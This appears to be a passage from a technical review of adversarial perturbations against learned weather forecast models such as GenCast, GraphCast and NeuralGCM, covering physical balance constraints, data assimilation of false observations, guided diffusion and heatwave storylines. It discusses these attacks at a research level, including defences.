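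To test the balance of the multivariate version, Melinc and colleagues assimilated one artificial observation above Ljubljana, which put the 500 hPa surface 30 m higher than the background did. The correction included clockwise winds around the raised area and warmer air beneath it, and the change of wind with height agreed well with thermal wind balance. In the tropics, they raised the total water vapour over the central Atlantic by 10 kg per square metre. The correction made winds converge near 900 hPa and diverge near 200 hPa, as expected where condensation heats the air. The balance equations used so far would not have produced that pattern.

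A learned prior rules out combinations of fields unlike those in its training data, including in the tropics. It would still allow a realistic state from another day, so an attack also needs a limit on the change to the latent vector. However, the decoder is a neural network, and an optimiser might find latent vectors that it decodes into unnatural weather.

The prior can also exclude too much. When Melinc and colleagues passed ECMWF's ensemble through the autoencoder, it preserved the variance of geopotential reasonably well but lost much of the fine-scale variance in wind and humidity. The 40 km filament of moisture that mattered for Cyclone Xynthia is too narrow for a 1° grid to represent. The latent vector has about 107 times fewer values than the state, so an attack whose gradient ignored weather patterns might keep only a tenth of its effect. Part of any reduction would come from excluding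 real detail that the autoencoder cannot represent, which makes the reduction harder to interpret than one caused by a balance penalty.

### What assimilation does to a false observation

If a perturbation enters through observations, the assimilation system applies B to it automatically. For observations that differ from the background by d, the correction in the simplest linear case is

δ = BHᵀ(HBHᵀ + R)⁻¹ d

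where H picks out the observed values from the state and R is the covariance of observation errors. Holm shows that the correction from a single observation is proportional to a column of B. Its shape thus comes entirely from B, and the observation determines only its sign and strength.

Return to the two grid points and let observations have the same error variance as the background. A false reading of +1 K at one point, with no reading at the other, changes the analysis by 0.50 K and 0.45 K. If an honest instrument at the second point agrees with the background, the changes fall to 0.37 K and 0.28 K. False readings at both points fare very differently depending on their pattern:

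| False readings | Change to the analysis | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| +1 K and +1 K | +0.66 K and +0.66 K | 66% |
| +1 K and −1 K | +0.09 K and −0.09 K | 9% |

Assimilation thus removes most of a fine-grained pattern and keeps most of a smooth one. Imgrund and colleagues bypassed this step by altering the gridded values directly. Four-dimensional assimilation also requires the corrected state to produce a forecast that fits the observations over the following hours.

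The filter also has a drawback, because it turns a false reading in one variable into a coherent disturbance in all of them, and balanced disturbances last. In Melinc and colleagues' experiment, the main effect of the single height observation moved east with the flow and was still present in their learned model's forecast after 48 hours, when it resembled the passage of a cold front. Its initial strength depended on how much weight the system gave its background. The correction was about five times as large when B was based on average forecast errors as when it was based on ECMWF's ensemble for that day.

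GraphDOP has no assimilation step, and although its coarse internal grid may smooth out some detail, nothing in it requires balance.

### Guided diffusion in GenCast

No published attack on a global learned model appears to enforce geostrophic and hydrostatic balance explicitly. Arif and colleagues propose attacking surface pressure as a next step, which would make consistency between variables more important. Two studies that were not designed as attacks come closer to a realistic perturbation.

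Besides rerunning the GenCast attack, Ueyama and colleagues developed a gentler way to reduce extreme rain, which uses GenCast as a learned prior. At each of its 20 refinement steps, GenCast estimates the finished state. Their method calculates how that estimate would affect rain in the target area 12 hours later and shifts it slightly towards less rain:

Z̃ᵢ = Ẑᵢ − λ∇R

Here Ẑᵢ is GenCast's estimate at step i, R is the average rain in the target area and λ is the strength of the guidance. GenCast then continues refining from the shifted estimate, and each further step can adjust the other values to be consistent with the shift. The method applies no guidance at the last noise level. The perturbation δ is the difference between the guided and unguided states.

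The following averages cover the same 219 cases of extreme rain as before, and show what happened when the perturbations made for GenCast went into GraphCast:

| | Less rain in GenCast | Less rain in GraphCast | Share of the effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, λ = 1,000 | 31% | 15% | 48% |
| Guidance, λ = 5,000 | 72% | 43% | 60% |
| Guidance, λ = 10,000 | 85% | 56% | 66% |
| Adversarial attack | 95% | 48% | 50% |

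The guided perturbations were smaller than the attack's at every strength and were concentrated in the lower and middle troposphere, where such rain forms. Rain often increased next to the target area instead of vanishing. The method was also faster, taking 8.4 seconds per case compared with 14.1 for the attack. With the strongest guidance, the effect was ten percentage points smaller than the attack's in GenCast and eight points larger in GraphCast, so using a learned prior did little to reduce the effect on this task.

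Transfer to GraphCast does not clearly show that a perturbation is realistic. Perturbations made with the weakest guidance should have stayed closest to the weather GenCast models as normal, yet they retained no larger a share of their effect in GraphCast than the attack did. Changes outside the target area are more informative. The attack altered rainfall there by an average of 0.44 mm in GenCast but only 0.03 mm in GraphCast, about the same as the guided perturbations did in GraphCast. Most of the attack's distant effects were therefore specific to GenCast, which is strong evidence of spurious sensitivity.

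Ueyama and colleagues also found that GenCast's internal values stayed closer to normal under guidance. That test is partly circular, since GenCast was used both to generate the perturbations and to evaluate them.

Ueyama and colleagues measured no balance residual, but there is reason to expect one, because the perturbations change only temperature and wind. The geopotential keeps its old values even where warmer air should make a layer thicker. They argue that the perturbations are too smooth to set off spurious gravity waves, but Hakim and Masanam's depression was broad, smooth and badly unbalanced, which shows that smoothness does not prevent such waves. Passing on the guided geopotential as well would be a simple improvement, and comparing the residuals before and after this change would show how much balance GenCast had supplied.

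### A hotter version of the 2021 heatwave

In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, Whittaker and Di Luca (2025) used NeuralGCM, which has a physics-based core, to search for starting states that would have made the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest worse. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how an extreme event might unfold, and it helps planners prepare for unprecedented events.

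Starting on 21 June, they ran the model for 11 days on a 2.8° grid and optimised the starting state for a high average temperature at 1000 hPa over the region in the last five days. In simplified form, they minimised

β T_ref / T̄ + Σᵢ λᵢ (δᵢ / δ_ref,i)²

where T̄ is that average temperature, T_ref a typical temperature, and δ_ref,i the average magnitude of variable i. The weights β and λᵢ set the balance between heat and a small perturbation, with the heaviest penalties on vorticity and divergence. The optimiser was Adam, applied to spherical harmonic coefficients.

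For comparison, they ran 75 forecasts with NeuralGCM's random variations. After 75 optimisation steps, the regional temperature peaked at 38.9 °C, which was 14.0 °C above the ensemble mean and, by their account, up to 3.7 °C above the most extreme member. Fifty steps gave a peak of 37.0 °C. A run on a finer 1.4° grid also exceeded every member of its ensemble.

Whittaker and Di Luca checked realism partly by looking at how the heat developed. The differences were small at first and grew into a stronger ridge over the region, with deeper troughs and higher ridges elsewhere. The largest changes were in waves that repeat two to five times around the globe, the kind associated with persistent heat. Near-surface wind, humidity and pressure stayed within the range of the ensemble.

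They also compared the largest changes to the starting state with the largest departures in the ensemble:

| | Optimised state, 75 steps | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 5.0 K | 7.6 K |
| Eastward wind | 5.6 m/s | 12.7 m/s |
| Northward wind | 4.1 m/s | 7.9 m/s |
| Specific humidity | 1.1 g/kg | 3.2 g/kg |
| Surface pressure | 0.005 hPa | 0 |

Comparing maxima is a weak test because it ignores how large the changes are elsewhere and how they fit together. The perturbation is in hydrostatic balance, since NeuralGCM computes heights from temperature and surface pressure instead of taking them as input, but it may not be in geostrophic balance. At 45° latitude, a geostrophically balanced 5 K temperature wave 2,000 km long and reaching from 1000 to 500 hPa would need wind changes that differ by 30 m/s between the bottom and top of that layer. The wind changes were at most 5.6 m/s in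 either direction, so they could differ by only about 11 m/s. The warmest part of the perturbation must therefore have been very broad, shallow or partly out of balance.

NeuralGCM's core would remove much of an unbalanced component within hours, so that component probably contributed little to the heatwave eight days later. With larger optimiser steps, the perturbations grew without making the forecast hotter and some runs became unstable, as the earlier analysis of inert components would suggest.

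It is harder to judge how much of the extra heat was possible in reality. Eight days ahead, the unperturbed model fell about 6 °C short of the observed peaks, so part of the optimised heat only made up for that shortfall. Whittaker and Di Luca also cite a 2023 study by Fischer and colleagues, who restarted a physics-based climate model 500 times with tiny random changes. The hottest run exceeded the original event by 2.9 °C in five-day average maximum temperature, so a hotter heatwave was possible in that model without any optimisation. Running the optimised state in a conventional forecast model would be a direct test, which Whittaker and Di Luca recommend but did not do. They also suggest replacing the penalty on perturbation size with hard constraints based on conservation laws.

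### When the sensitivity is real

A balanced perturbation that changes a forecast may not reveal a fault in the model, because it may exploit an instability that the atmosphere also has. Froelich and Engelke count even the heatwave states that Whittaker and Di Luca made for research as adversarial examples.

The best evidence for this objection comes from *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2026). It used the learned model FuXi to find the perturbations of limited size that most altered five-day typhoon forecasts, which is the same problem as an untargeted attack. These perturbations also grew substantially in WRF, a physics-based model, and their effects on the surrounding weather developed much as they had in FuXi. Optimising through a neural network can therefore find disturbances that the equations of motion also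 amplify, though the distant rainfall changes in GenCast clearly were not of this kind.

The reply that the forecast is manipulated either way is correct about the harm. If someone plants a false disturbance in the analysis, people may evacuate the wrong stretch of coast whether or not a perfect model would have erred as well. But the reply does not answer the objection as a point about the model, and an attack that would mislead even a perfect model calls for a different defence from one that exploits a flaw in the learned model.

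Retraining can reduce a spurious sensitivity, and comparing the forecast with one from a second model started from the same analysis may reveal the attack. If the sensitivity is real, however, training the model not to respond to the false disturbance would also weaken its response to genuine ones and make its forecasts worse. A physics-based model given the same false analysis would produce much the same error in that case, so agreement between models would not rule out an attack. Defenders would instead have to protect the observations and check them against independent measurements before the forecast is run.
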